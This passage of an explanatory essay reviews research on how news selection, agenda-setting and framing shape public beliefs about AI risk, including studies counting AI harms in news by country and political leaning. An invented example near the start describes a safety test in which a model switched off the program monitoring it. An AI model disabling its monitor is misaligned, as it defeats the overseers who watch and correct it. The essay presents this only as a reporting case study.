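# How News Selection and Framing Shape Public Beliefs About Advanced AI Risk

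## How news reports can shape beliefs about a risk people have not experienced

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause serious harm. The harms range from immediate to existential. Immediate harms are those AI does or could do now, such as job loss, biased decisions, misinformation and fraud. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers classify these risks in many ways. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted news stories with a scheme from the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risks.

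Some people have experienced immediate harms from AI, such as a phone call from a cloned voice or a job application rejected by software. But nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and very few people have watched researchers test a model for dangerous behaviour, so almost everyone depends on reports to learn about such risks. The American journalist Walter Lippmann described this dependence in 1922. He wrote that for most citizens public affairs are "out of reach, out of sight, out of mind", and that news supplies much of what he called the pictures in their heads. McCombs's *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* takes Lippmann's remark as the starting point for the research tradition that McCombs helped to found.

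News coverage seems to have more influence when an issue is remote from people's lives. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, reviewed three decades of studies and found mixed evidence that, on the whole, supported the idea that coverage affects what the public thinks important. The link was clearest for issues that most people do not experience directly, such as foreign policy and government scandal. Extinction by AI is also very remote from daily experience, whereas people can ask colleagues and neighbours about losing a job to software.

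Suppose an AI company publishes a long safety report, and one page describes a test in which a model switched off the program monitoring it. A reporter writes only about that page. An editor puts the article at the top of the website. The headline, wording and quoted experts make the test look like either a near miss or a laboratory curiosity. A friend shares the article, or an algorithm places it in a feed, and a reader accepts it, doubts it or scrolls past. Communication researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly on topics much older than AI.

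### Who lets a story through

The social scientist Kurt Lewin used the word "gatekeeper" for a person who decides what passes through a channel. White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964) applied the idea to news by studying one wire editor at a morning newspaper in a Midwestern city of 100,000. The editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", chose the national and international stories for the front page. For a week in February 1949, he kept every agency dispatch he rejected and wrote his reasons on the copy after each shift. Of the about 12,400 column inches he received from three news agencies, he printed 1,297, roughly a tenth.

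Some of the editor's notes openly reflect his tastes. He wrote "He's too Red" on one dispatch, and on another that he did not care for suicides. White concluded that news selection is highly subjective, but his tally suggests that practical limits also mattered. Of about 1,330 reasons for rejecting stories, 640 were a lack of space or a late arrival. A story with a good chance of making the front page at 7:30 p.m. might have none at 11 p.m.

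One editor in one week is thin evidence about editors in general. In the introduction to the reprint, White reports that Walter Gieber studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin in 1956, found them passive, and saw little sign that they examined incoming copy critically. Routine may therefore explain more of editors' choices than prejudice does. Mr. Gates could also choose only from what reporters, rewrite staff, bureau chiefs and agency editors had passed on, and they had already discarded most of what happened in the world that week. Likewise, if no reporter reads as far as the page about the monitoring program in the invented safety report, no editor can decide whether to print that information.

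### Prominence and the public agenda

Editors also decide a story's size, its position on the page and how many days it runs. The amount and prominence of coverage influence which issues the public considers important, an effect called agenda-setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen gave the idea its best-known form in 1963, when he wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about.

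In a study published in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested whether the issues voters considered most important matched those the news covered most. They conducted it in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. According to *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009), they asked 100 undecided registered voters what concerned them most, and which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured political coverage in the outlets these voters used: four local newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the evening news on NBC and CBS. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the order of coverage almost perfectly.

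Researchers usually express such a match as a rank correlation, a number that runs from −1 (one list is the reverse of the other) to +1 (the lists are identical). For each issue they take the difference between its rank in the coverage and its rank among the public, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* issues and a sum of squares *S*, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Here is an invented case with five issues:

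| Issue | Rank in coverage | Rank among the public | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prices | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Health care | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Crime | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| AI | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 4, and *n*(*n*² − 1) is 5 × 24, or 120. The correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8.

A correlation of 0.8 looks high, and McCombs reports that most studies find +0.50 or better. But it doesn't show which ranking influenced the other, because swapping the coverage and public rankings still gives 0.8. Editors may have influenced the public, or the public may equally have influenced editors, who watch audience figures and know what sells. It's also possible that prices really did rise and that journalists and shoppers both noticed. With only five issues, chance alone would produce a match this good about once in fifteen tries, since eight of the 120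 possible orderings give 0.8 or more.

The Chapel Hill study covered one town at one moment. It compared overall coverage of each issue with voters' overall concern about it, so it did not establish that the voters who saw the most coverage of an issue cared about it most. A pattern that holds for a whole population can be weak or absent among individuals. In *A Matter of Perspective?*, Geiß (2022) matched about 24,000 German news stories to about 21,500 interviews from the elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017, and analysed the data in 20 ways to measure how much this matters. Every analysis supported agenda-setting. Coverage explained up to 27.6% of the variation when he compared issues across the whole population, but at most 0.9% of the variation in how individuals changed their answers between two interviews.

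Both figures can be right, because one person's answer to "what is the most important problem?" varies for many personal reasons, and averaging over thousands of people removes most of that variation. Geiß adds that many people may react to an issue in the news, but not in proportion to the number of stories they saw. When coverage of AI and public concern about AI rise together on a chart, the effect on any one reader is probably far smaller than it appears from the chart.

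Tracking news coverage and public concern over time helps show which came first, and occasionally rules out another explanation. Weaver and colleagues describe Ghanem's study of Texas between 1992 and 1994. The share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third while the crime rate fell, so worsening crime cannot have driven both the coverage and the concern. Over two and a half years, the correlation between newspaper coverage and later public concern was 0.70. Other causes, such as politicians campaigning on crime, are still possible.

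### Altered newscasts and priming

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested directly whether news coverage changes people's priorities by altering the coverage they watched. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to take part. On the first day, participants rated the importance of eight national problems. On each of the next four days, they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had cut some stories and inserted others from an archive. On the sixth day, 24 hours after the last broadcast, participants rated the problems again.

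In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw about eighteen minutes of reports on weaknesses in American defence, spread over the week, and 15 people saw no defence stories. Those who saw the reports ranked defence sixth of the eight problems beforehand and second afterwards. In the other group, its rank held steady. A second experiment three months later used three groups and three problems. Defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw defence stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw pollution stories. Inflation did not move, probably because participants had initially given it an average of 18.5 points out of 20, which left little room for it to rise.

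Because the researchers decided who saw what, these results provide evidence about causation that the Chapel Hill study could not. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, not individuals, so each comparison rested on only a handful of independent units. They did not check whether the effect lasted more than a day. A change in rank can also make a shift look bigger than it was. In the first experiment, the gap that opened between the two groups on defence was about 1.7 points on the underlying scale, which ran from 4 to 20.

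The stories had less effect on how important viewers considered the problem when the viewers raised objections to them. One participant, for example, noted that a reporter on toxic waste had admitted having no evidence of a link to lung disease. Viewers who made such objections tended to be those who knew the most about politics. How much viewers remembered of the stories made no difference. The result is discouraging for AI, since few readers know enough about how companies test models to object to a story about a test.

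Iyengar and colleagues also used the experiments to introduce priming, the effect by which coverage of an issue gives that issue more weight when people judge a leader. They asked participants to rate President Carter's handling of each problem and then his overall performance. In the second experiment, the correlation between their ratings of him on defence and overall was 0.88 among people who had watched defence stories and 0.53 among those who had not. Inflation stories had a similar effect (0.63 against 0.39), even though they had not made inflation seem more important. The first experiment's results were less consistent, with one of three comparisons opposite to the expected direction.

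Later experiments, collected in Iyengar and Kinder's book *News That Matters*, gave priming firmer support. McCombs notes that the effect grew when stories stressed the president's responsibility for the problem. If AI follows the same pattern, a month of stories about dangerous models could change how voters rate a government without changing what they think of AI. The effect could be larger if the stories treat safety as the government's job.

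### Framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) provides the standard definition: to frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning easier to notice, find meaningful and remember. In the article about the monitoring program, the headline, the opening sentence and the choice of whom to quote can all do this. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Stories using this frame presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

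A reporter could fit the safety test into at least two such packages without writing a false sentence. In one, a machine has escaped human control, companies racing each other are to blame, their conduct is reckless, and governments should make them stop. In the other, testers caught a software fault in time, the company deserves credit for publishing it, and the remedy is more testing.

Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, takes this distinction from earlier work by Chong and Druckman. An emphasis frame highlights one aspect of an issue at the expense of others. For example, an article on a new model may focus on the drugs it could help discover, or on the chance that people lose control of it. An equivalence frame presents the same facts in different words.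 If a researcher estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe, a headline can describe this as a 10% chance that AI ends in disaster or a 90% chance that it does not.

In the classic equivalence experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would kill 600 people. The first would certainly save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Entman reports that 72% chose the first programme when it was described this way, but 22% chose it when the description said that 400 people would die. The outcomes were the same, so the wording must account for the fifty-point difference.

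Emphasis frames are harder to draw a clean conclusion from, because someone who reads about drug discovery learns different facts from someone who reads about loss of control. If their opinions then differ, the cause may be the new information rather than the framing. Graves-Sandriman quotes critics who call definitions based on salience "too loose to have practical value". Their criticism is reasonable, but most framing in the news is of this looser kind, because journalists choose what an article is about and rarely choose between two wordings of one number. Headlines also should not be expected to produce fifty-point swings, since the disease problem asks people to pick between two gambles in an imaginary emergency and has no news source for them to distrust.

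The wording of poll questions also frames issues. Entman cites research from the AIDS epidemic in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with the disease when the question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health. Two polls on AI can produce different results for the same reason.

How a story frames an issue can also affect how important the issue seems. In the Texas study, public concern correlated slightly more strongly with the number of stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person (0.78) than with crime coverage in general (0.70). Texans worried less about gang fights and murders in New York than about robberies of ordinary people nearby. Entman warns, though, against inferring effects from the text alone, because salience also depends on the reader. A frame that researchers find in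 an article may not affect its audience.

### How a story reaches a reader

Mr. Gates chose the only front page his readers got, but a person with a phone gets a mixture selected by many sources. In *Curated Flows*, Thorson and Wells (2016) proposed mapping this mixture from the individual's side. They argue that several kinds of actor play comparable roles in selecting what a person sees: journalists, the person's own choices of what to follow, friends and other contacts, advertisers, and the algorithms that rank a feed. The report on the safety test might reach one reader through a newspaper's app, another through an alarmed cousin, and a third not at all.

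The traditional gatekeepers of news are still relevant. *Who is Curating My Political Feed?* (Shamir, Oser and Grinberg, 2023) examined the accounts that 606,112 registered American voters followed on Twitter during the 2020 presidential campaign. For most of them, friends and other ordinary users supplied a meaningful share of the available political content, but most of that content originally came from media organisations, journalists or politicians. For nearly 20% of the voters, media organisations were the main source and reached them directly. The data cover what was available in people's feeds, not what Twitter's algorithm displayed or what anyone read, which only the company knew. They also cover only one platform in 2020, before many people began asking chatbots about the news.

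The blogger Snurb (2018) summarises a conference talk by Thorson in *Factors That Determine Incidental News Exposure in the U.S.* Snurb reports that in the weeks before the 2016 election, better-educated people were more likely to come across news they had not looked for, and that an existing interest in news also seemed to matter.

### What the reader does with it

Heavy coverage can fail to influence the public. McCombs gives the example of the scandal over President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, which filled the American news for months but did not persuade most of the public that it was a fit basis for judging Clinton's record in office. He explains such cases by people's "need for orientation", which is high when a subject seems both relevant to them and uncertain. Among people with a high need, the correlation between the issues in newspapers and their own priorities was 0.68, compared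 with 0.29 among people with a low need. For television, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.05. Almost everyone is uncertain about advanced AI, but people differ more over whether it is relevant to them. If McCombs's explanation is right, the influence of AI coverage should depend mostly on how relevant people think AI is to them.

News coverage can affect whether people are aware of a risk, how likely they think it is, how much they worry about it, and how high they rank it against other issues. A reader of the article on the safety test may learn of a risk for the first time without thinking it likely. Worry follows perceived likelihood only loosely, so a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% may worry more than someone who puts it at 30%. Pollsters often measure how high people rank an issue, known as issue priority, by asking them to name the single most important problem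 facing the country. Worry about AI can double without changing the results of such a poll if the people who are worried still name the cost of living.

Studies often blur these outcomes. Iyengar and colleagues measured importance by adding up answers to four questions: how important a problem was, whether the government should do more about it, how much the participant personally cared, and how often it came up in conversation. The answers were correlated closely enough to justify adding them up, but the total cannot distinguish a worried viewer from one whose priorities had changed. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that researchers often used the terms perception, attitude, opinion and trust interchangeably.

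A study's method limits what it can establish. A content analysis, which systematically codes many news items into categories, can show what the news contained but not what people took from it. A survey experiment, which randomly assigns what each respondent reads before answering, can show that a text changed the answers, though usually only for a short while and in an artificial setting. A repeated cross-section, which asks a fresh sample the same question each time, can show that public opinion shifted overall but not which people changed their minds. A panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once, can show who changed their minds and whether their news diet (the mix of sources and stories a person sees) differed from other people's, but some other trait may explain both differences.

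Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues collected were surveys, 12.4% were survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news media. Artificial general intelligence, the kind of system most extinction warnings are about, hardly appeared in them.

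## Which AI risks the news reports, by country and political leaning

Many researchers have analysed news about AI, but few have counted which risks it reports. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the widest count, covering 27 countries. The same three researchers also compared six of those countries using the MIT categories mentioned above. In each analysis, which risk ranks first depends partly on which articles they collected, what categories they used, how they assigned articles to those categories, and how they counted the results.

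### A count across 27 countries

Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database that monitors online news worldwide, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Their roughly 40 search terms included "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT" and "deepfake", but also terms that match articles about older technology, such as "speech recognition", "driverless car" and "virtual reality". The search returned 1,218,058 articles.

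The researchers kept only national news outlets, dropped those without a usable rating of political leaning, and tried to download the articles from the rest. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links blocked nearly three-quarters of the downloads. That left 42,853 articles, of which 43% were American. India and the UK each supplied between 11% and 12%, Iceland supplied six articles, and Latin America supplied none.

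GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, did most of the reading. It first marked which articles described any effect of AI, good or bad. It then wrote a one-sentence summary of every harm in those articles, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Finally, it gave each summary one of 32 labels, such as privacy, economic harm or over-reliance. To build the list of labels, the researchers started with an existing classification of the risks named in government and company policies. They added 16 categories it lacked, including extinction and environmental damage, and grouped the labels into 12 broader categories.

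To check the labels, two of the researchers coded 1,060 summaries by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.97, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4o chose the same broad category as they did for only 64% of the summaries. The researchers considered many of its other choices plausible, but judged that it had put 14.6% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category.

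GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely between categories. For existential risk, it found about 36 of the 38 true cases, a recall (the share of true cases found) of 0.95. It also added about 12 false ones, so its precision (the share of its choices that were correct) was 0.75. The F1 score, which combines recall (*R*) and precision (*P*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), was 0.84. These figures suggest that the model somewhat overcounts existential risk. It did far worse on summaries that described no real harm, recognising only 5% of the 97 in the test.

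The researchers reported results only for the six categories with a recall of at least 0.7. The six they left out, which include malfunctions, security failures and invented facts, account for about a third of all the harms. In the instructions to GPT-4o printed in the appendix, the definition of "existential threats" mistakenly repeats the one for unequal access to AI. The model still found nearly all the extinction cases, so either the error is only in the printed version or the model relied on the label.

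| Category | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | 31.1% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 19.2% |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | 7.0% |
| Content safety | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 1.2% |

(The study's abstract lists content safety ahead of cognitive risks, but its results put cognitive risks well ahead.)

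Societal risks come first partly because the category is so broad, covering job loss, financial instability, deception, election interference and damage to journalism. Legal risks include privacy, discrimination, copyright and crime. Cognitive risks include loneliness, over-reliance and loss of creativity, and content safety covers material such as child abuse images and hate speech. Existential risk is a single label, whereas each of these categories combines several. Even among single labels, it appeared in fewer articles than economic harm (25.3%), deception (18.5%), privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%).

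Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in all six world regions. Societal risks appeared in 55.6% of African articles and 43.0% of Middle Eastern ones (here, only Israel and Turkey). Content safety ranged from 6.2% in Asia to 15.6% in the Middle East. Existential risk was at 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America, and was lowest in Africa. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the technology industry's influence or shared ideas of what is newsworthy could explain the similarity across regions. Collecting only English-language articles probably also made the regions look more alike, since an Indian or Nigerian outlet that publishes in English may follow British and American news more closely than one that publishes in Hindi or Hausa.

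### How the counting rule changes the ranking

Suppose an article opens with a scientist's warning that AI could cause human extinction. Further down, it mentions illustrators losing work and a deepfake video of a candidate. GPT-4o would summarise three harms. The job losses and the deepfake both belong to the societal category, and only the warning is existential. How much this article adds to each category depends on the rule:

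| Counting rule | Societal | Existential |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each category the article mentions | 1 | 1 |
| One point for each harm | 2 | 1 |
| One point for the article's main subject | 0 | 1 |

Allaham and colleagues used the first rule for their main results, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Under this rule, a passing mention of extinction in the last paragraph counts as much as a whole article about it. They also published totals under the second rule, which lower the existential share from 7.2% to 3.5% and place it ninth of the 12 categories. Neither set of figures shows how many articles were mainly about extinction.

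The choice of denominator matters as much. The 7.2% is existential risk's share of the articles that reported some harm, and most articles about AI reported none. Its share of all 42,853 articles is about 2.8%. The same dataset could therefore be used to argue that the press ignores extinction or that it is obsessed with it.

### Six countries and the MIT categories

Allaham and colleagues presented the second study at a conference on AI ethics in 2025. They used the same database, dates and search terms as in the first, but collected articles only from outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They obtained the text of 31,252 articles and used GPT-4o to identify harms in 12,385 of them. The larger study also covers all six countries, so the two samples probably share many articles and the studies cannot independently confirm each other.

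GPT-4o now sorted the harms into the seven MIT categories. Its average F1 score was 0.90 on 300 harms the researchers had labelled by hand, compared with 0.60 in the larger study. The researchers also checked the model's summaries against 50 articles and found the summaries accurate for 48. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the sorting exactly because the appendix prints the larger study's 32-label instructions instead of instructions with the MIT categories.

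The table shows the percentage of each country's harm-reporting articles that mention each type of risk.

| Category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
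| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

In the whole sample, socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common risk (36% of articles), followed by malicious use (33%). This ranking largely reflects American outlets, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the articles. Malicious use ranked first in the UK, India, Australia and Israel, and it led by 37% to 34% when the American articles were excluded.

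The differences between countries were statistically significant for every category except privacy and security. They may reflect individual outlets rather than national cultures, because one outlet can dominate a country's sample. The *Daily Maverick* published 72% of the South African articles and the *Jerusalem Post* 71% of the Israeli ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic harm may reflect the importance of social justice there, but the interests of one newsroom would explain it equally well. The figure also comes from only 206 articles, so sampling error alone could put the true value between about 38% and 51%.

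No row in the table measures existential risk. The MIT scheme's "AI system safety" category includes AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests, but also chatbots that give wrong answers, models whose decisions nobody can explain, and questions about the welfare of AI systems. The American figure of 20.1% for this category therefore should not be read as the share of coverage about losing control of AI.

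AI system safety can disappear as a category when articles are sorted differently. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained at least one AI term and one risk term. Software grouped words that tend to appear together into 18 topics. Shen kept the 14 topics in which at least five of the 20 most typical articles discussed an AI harm, then compared each topic's 50 leading words with the MIT definitions. Ten topics counted toward the category of socioeconomic and environmental harm. AI system safety received no weight, even though the collection includes the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction".

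Shen studied one business newspaper over a longer period, but the method probably explains more of the drop from about a fifth of articles to zero. Stories about extinction use many of the same words as other stories about AI companies and regulation, so sorting by topic can put them in larger groups. Category names can also mislead. Shen's misinformation measure came from a single topic, which peaked mainly when the newspaper covered AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act.

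### Left- and right-leaning American outlets

Allaham and colleagues grouped outlets by political leaning using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by researchers and journalists. About 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets, more than three-quarters of them from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the *Daily Caller*. About 980 came from left-leaning outlets, with Mashable, *Slate* and Vox contributing the most. The better-known outlets were mostly in the groups nearer the centre, with *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* in left-centre and *Forbes* and Fox Business in right-centre. The comparison between left and right is therefore mainly between online magazines and small, opinionated sites.

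Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% from left-leaning ones. The gap was wider for discrimination and toxicity, which appeared in 36.1% of articles on the right and 24.9% on the left. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was more common on the left, at 36.7% compared with 25.7% on the right. Right-centre outlets had the highest share for that category, 40.2%, so its coverage did not rise steadily from right to left.

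In Entman's terms, right-leaning and left-leaning outlets agreed that AI was biased or open to abuse but disagreed about who was to blame and who suffered. In coverage of discrimination, right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn "the founding fathers as people of color" and that training on Wikipedia could skew ChatGPT against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, and on a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. In coverage of malicious use, right-leaning outlets wrote about attempts to "make AI woke" and "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that could "push far-right agenda on social media".

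Allaham and colleagues give these phrases as examples and do not count how often such language occurred. Some of the wording may be GPT-4o's, since the researchers worked from summaries it had written. The earlier studies of British news that they cite had mixed results. A 2018 study by Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but a later study of headlines by Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation.

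American outlets also differed by political leaning in how they covered AI system safety. Left-leaning articles tended to describe unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT that lacks "a real moral compass", while right-leaning articles focused more on catastrophe, including "some sort of existential catastrophe" that wipes out humankind. The 27-country study found a similar pattern: right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their harm-reporting articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. In Oceania the right-leaning figure was 23.1%, but the published percentages for that group are consistent with a total of only 13 articles, three of which mentioned existential risk. An outlet's leaning is an unreliable guide to its readers' politics.

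### From printed articles to beliefs

Allaham and colleagues treat a risk's share of coverage as a sign of how important the media consider it, and suggest that such coverage helps set the public's agenda. But they had no data on readers. Their counts give a front-page investigation the same weight as a short post with few readers, although agenda-setting depends on prominence as well as volume. *Forbes* supplied 836 articles to the six-country sample and *The New York Times* 366. These totals partly reflect how many articles each outlet publishes and how many the software could download, but not how many people read them. Neither study coded tone or which experts journalists quoted, and both could affect what readers conclude.

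Someone who read one article a day, chosen at random from the 42,853, would come across existential risk only about ten times a year and economic harm about 35 times. Actual exposure depends on what people read, and could range from no warnings about existential risk in a year for someone who reads only the sports pages to ten in an afternoon for someone who follows AI researchers on social media. Readers might also remember ten vivid warnings longer than 35 routine stories about jobs.

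Even if the public ranked these risks in the same order as the coverage, that match, like the one in Chapel Hill, would not show that the coverage had influenced anyone.

### Coverage since 2024

Both samples end in October 2024, so they exclude the surge of extinction stories in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. In Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), a columnist described a "tidal wave" of coverage. The American public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode to the subject, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). In Ireland, Linehan (2026) wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left the public "uncomfortably short on answers". These reactions make it very likely that extinction received more attention than before, but they do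 not measure its share of coverage.

The available counts measure other things. Shen found that articles with both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. Some of these articles mention AI and an unrelated risk, and the series ends nine months before the resignation. In *TIME*, Booth (2026) reported that entries in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, the year's entries had passed the total for 2024. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-analysis company CARMA, covers 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets, but its sample ends in June 2026. Its highlighted topics include military uses of AI, a backlash among young people and the role of chief executives.

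Reports of AI harm have increased, but they don't necessarily take up a larger share of AI news, because AI news has grown too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, monitors AI incidents and hazards in the news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but stable relative to all AI-related events. On the monitor's website, it now describes incidents as a falling share of AI news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some gained attention relative to others.

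The monitor would be a poor measure of the September surge in any case. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it relies on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event together. Thousands of articles about one resignation could therefore add only one event to the total.

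## How leading US newspapers describe AI and whom they quote

Some critics of AI journalism say reporters repeat companies' promises about their products, while others say reporters spread alarm about doomsday. The risk counts by Allaham and colleagues cannot settle this dispute, because they leave out tone, benefits and sources.

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* relies partly on a 2018 study of British news by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, which Nielsen used to direct. In that study, led by J. Scott Brennen, nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues examined 30 studies and concluded that most had found "largely positive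 evaluations and economic framing" of AI. The review appeared in 2023, so it mainly describes news from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the second complaint in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Weiss-Blatt recalls a June 2023 *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and attributes such headlines to readers' appetite for threatening news. A *Guardian* writer reported that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios.

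Both complaints can be true of the same article. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) describes a "strange synergy" between people who hype AI's capabilities and people who create fear of them. If an executive says a new model will soon outthink every living scientist, reporters can use the claim for both excited and frightening headlines.

In *From Hype to Reality*, Fermiano and Goerg (2025) interviewed 12 specialists for the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism. One specialist said that reporters "just echo what someone says". A few objected that reporters focused on existential risk at the expense of bias, privacy and working conditions. Most of the 12 were themselves sceptical or critical of AI, so their complaints are weak evidence about the news.

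### Three newspapers in the year before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined the full text of 208 articles, including some opinion pieces, from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, and the sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers selected articles that a news database listed as mainly about AI and that discussed it in the title or first paragraph.

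Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables. The most important variable was whether an article gave more weight to AI's benefits and opportunities or to its problems, risks and technical limits. A possible harm counted as much as a certain one, unless the article called it unlikely. The students also recorded whom each article cited and whether it dealt with the past, present or future. They noted whether it used hype rhetoric (extremely positive or grandiose expectations) or disappointment rhetoric (statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations).

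To check that the students applied the scheme consistently, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha on a subset of the articles. Alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is how much the students disagreed and *D*ₑ is how much they would disagree by chance. If they would disagree on half the articles by chance but disagreed on a tenth, alpha would be 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. The scores were generally above 0.80, which is considered high.

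| Group of articles | Number | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Cites only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Cites invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Cites only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |
| All articles | 208 | 37% | 46% |

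Articles that stressed benefits outnumbered those that stressed costs, but mostly because the *Journal* supplied nearly half the sample. If each newspaper had equal weight, about 42% of articles would stress benefits and 40% would stress costs.

Vicsek and colleagues nevertheless call the coverage cautious, because most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment rhetoric, and disappointment was more common than hype. Disappointment sometimes ran through a whole article, as in a *New York Times* piece on the failed ambitions of IBM's Watson system. Hype was usually confined to a sentence or two connected to someone in the industry with a stake in the product. Even the *Journal*, the most positive of the three newspapers, published articles criticising AI hype.

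About 90% of the articles dealt mainly with the present. The most common benefit, mentioned in 57% of articles, was that an AI system worked well, and the most common drawback, mentioned in 53%, was that a system worked badly. About a quarter of the articles mentioned bias or inequality, and a similar share mentioned power, regulation and oversight.

Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. The complaint about alarmist coverage has almost no support in these newspapers for that year. The complaint about company promises fits the 52 articles, a quarter of the total, that quoted only people invested in the product.

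Cautious coverage can still be inaccurate. Some of these articles told readers to lower their expectations of AI months before ChatGPT's release, and AI systems have since become far more capable than the ones those articles described.

### How the choice of sources shapes a frame

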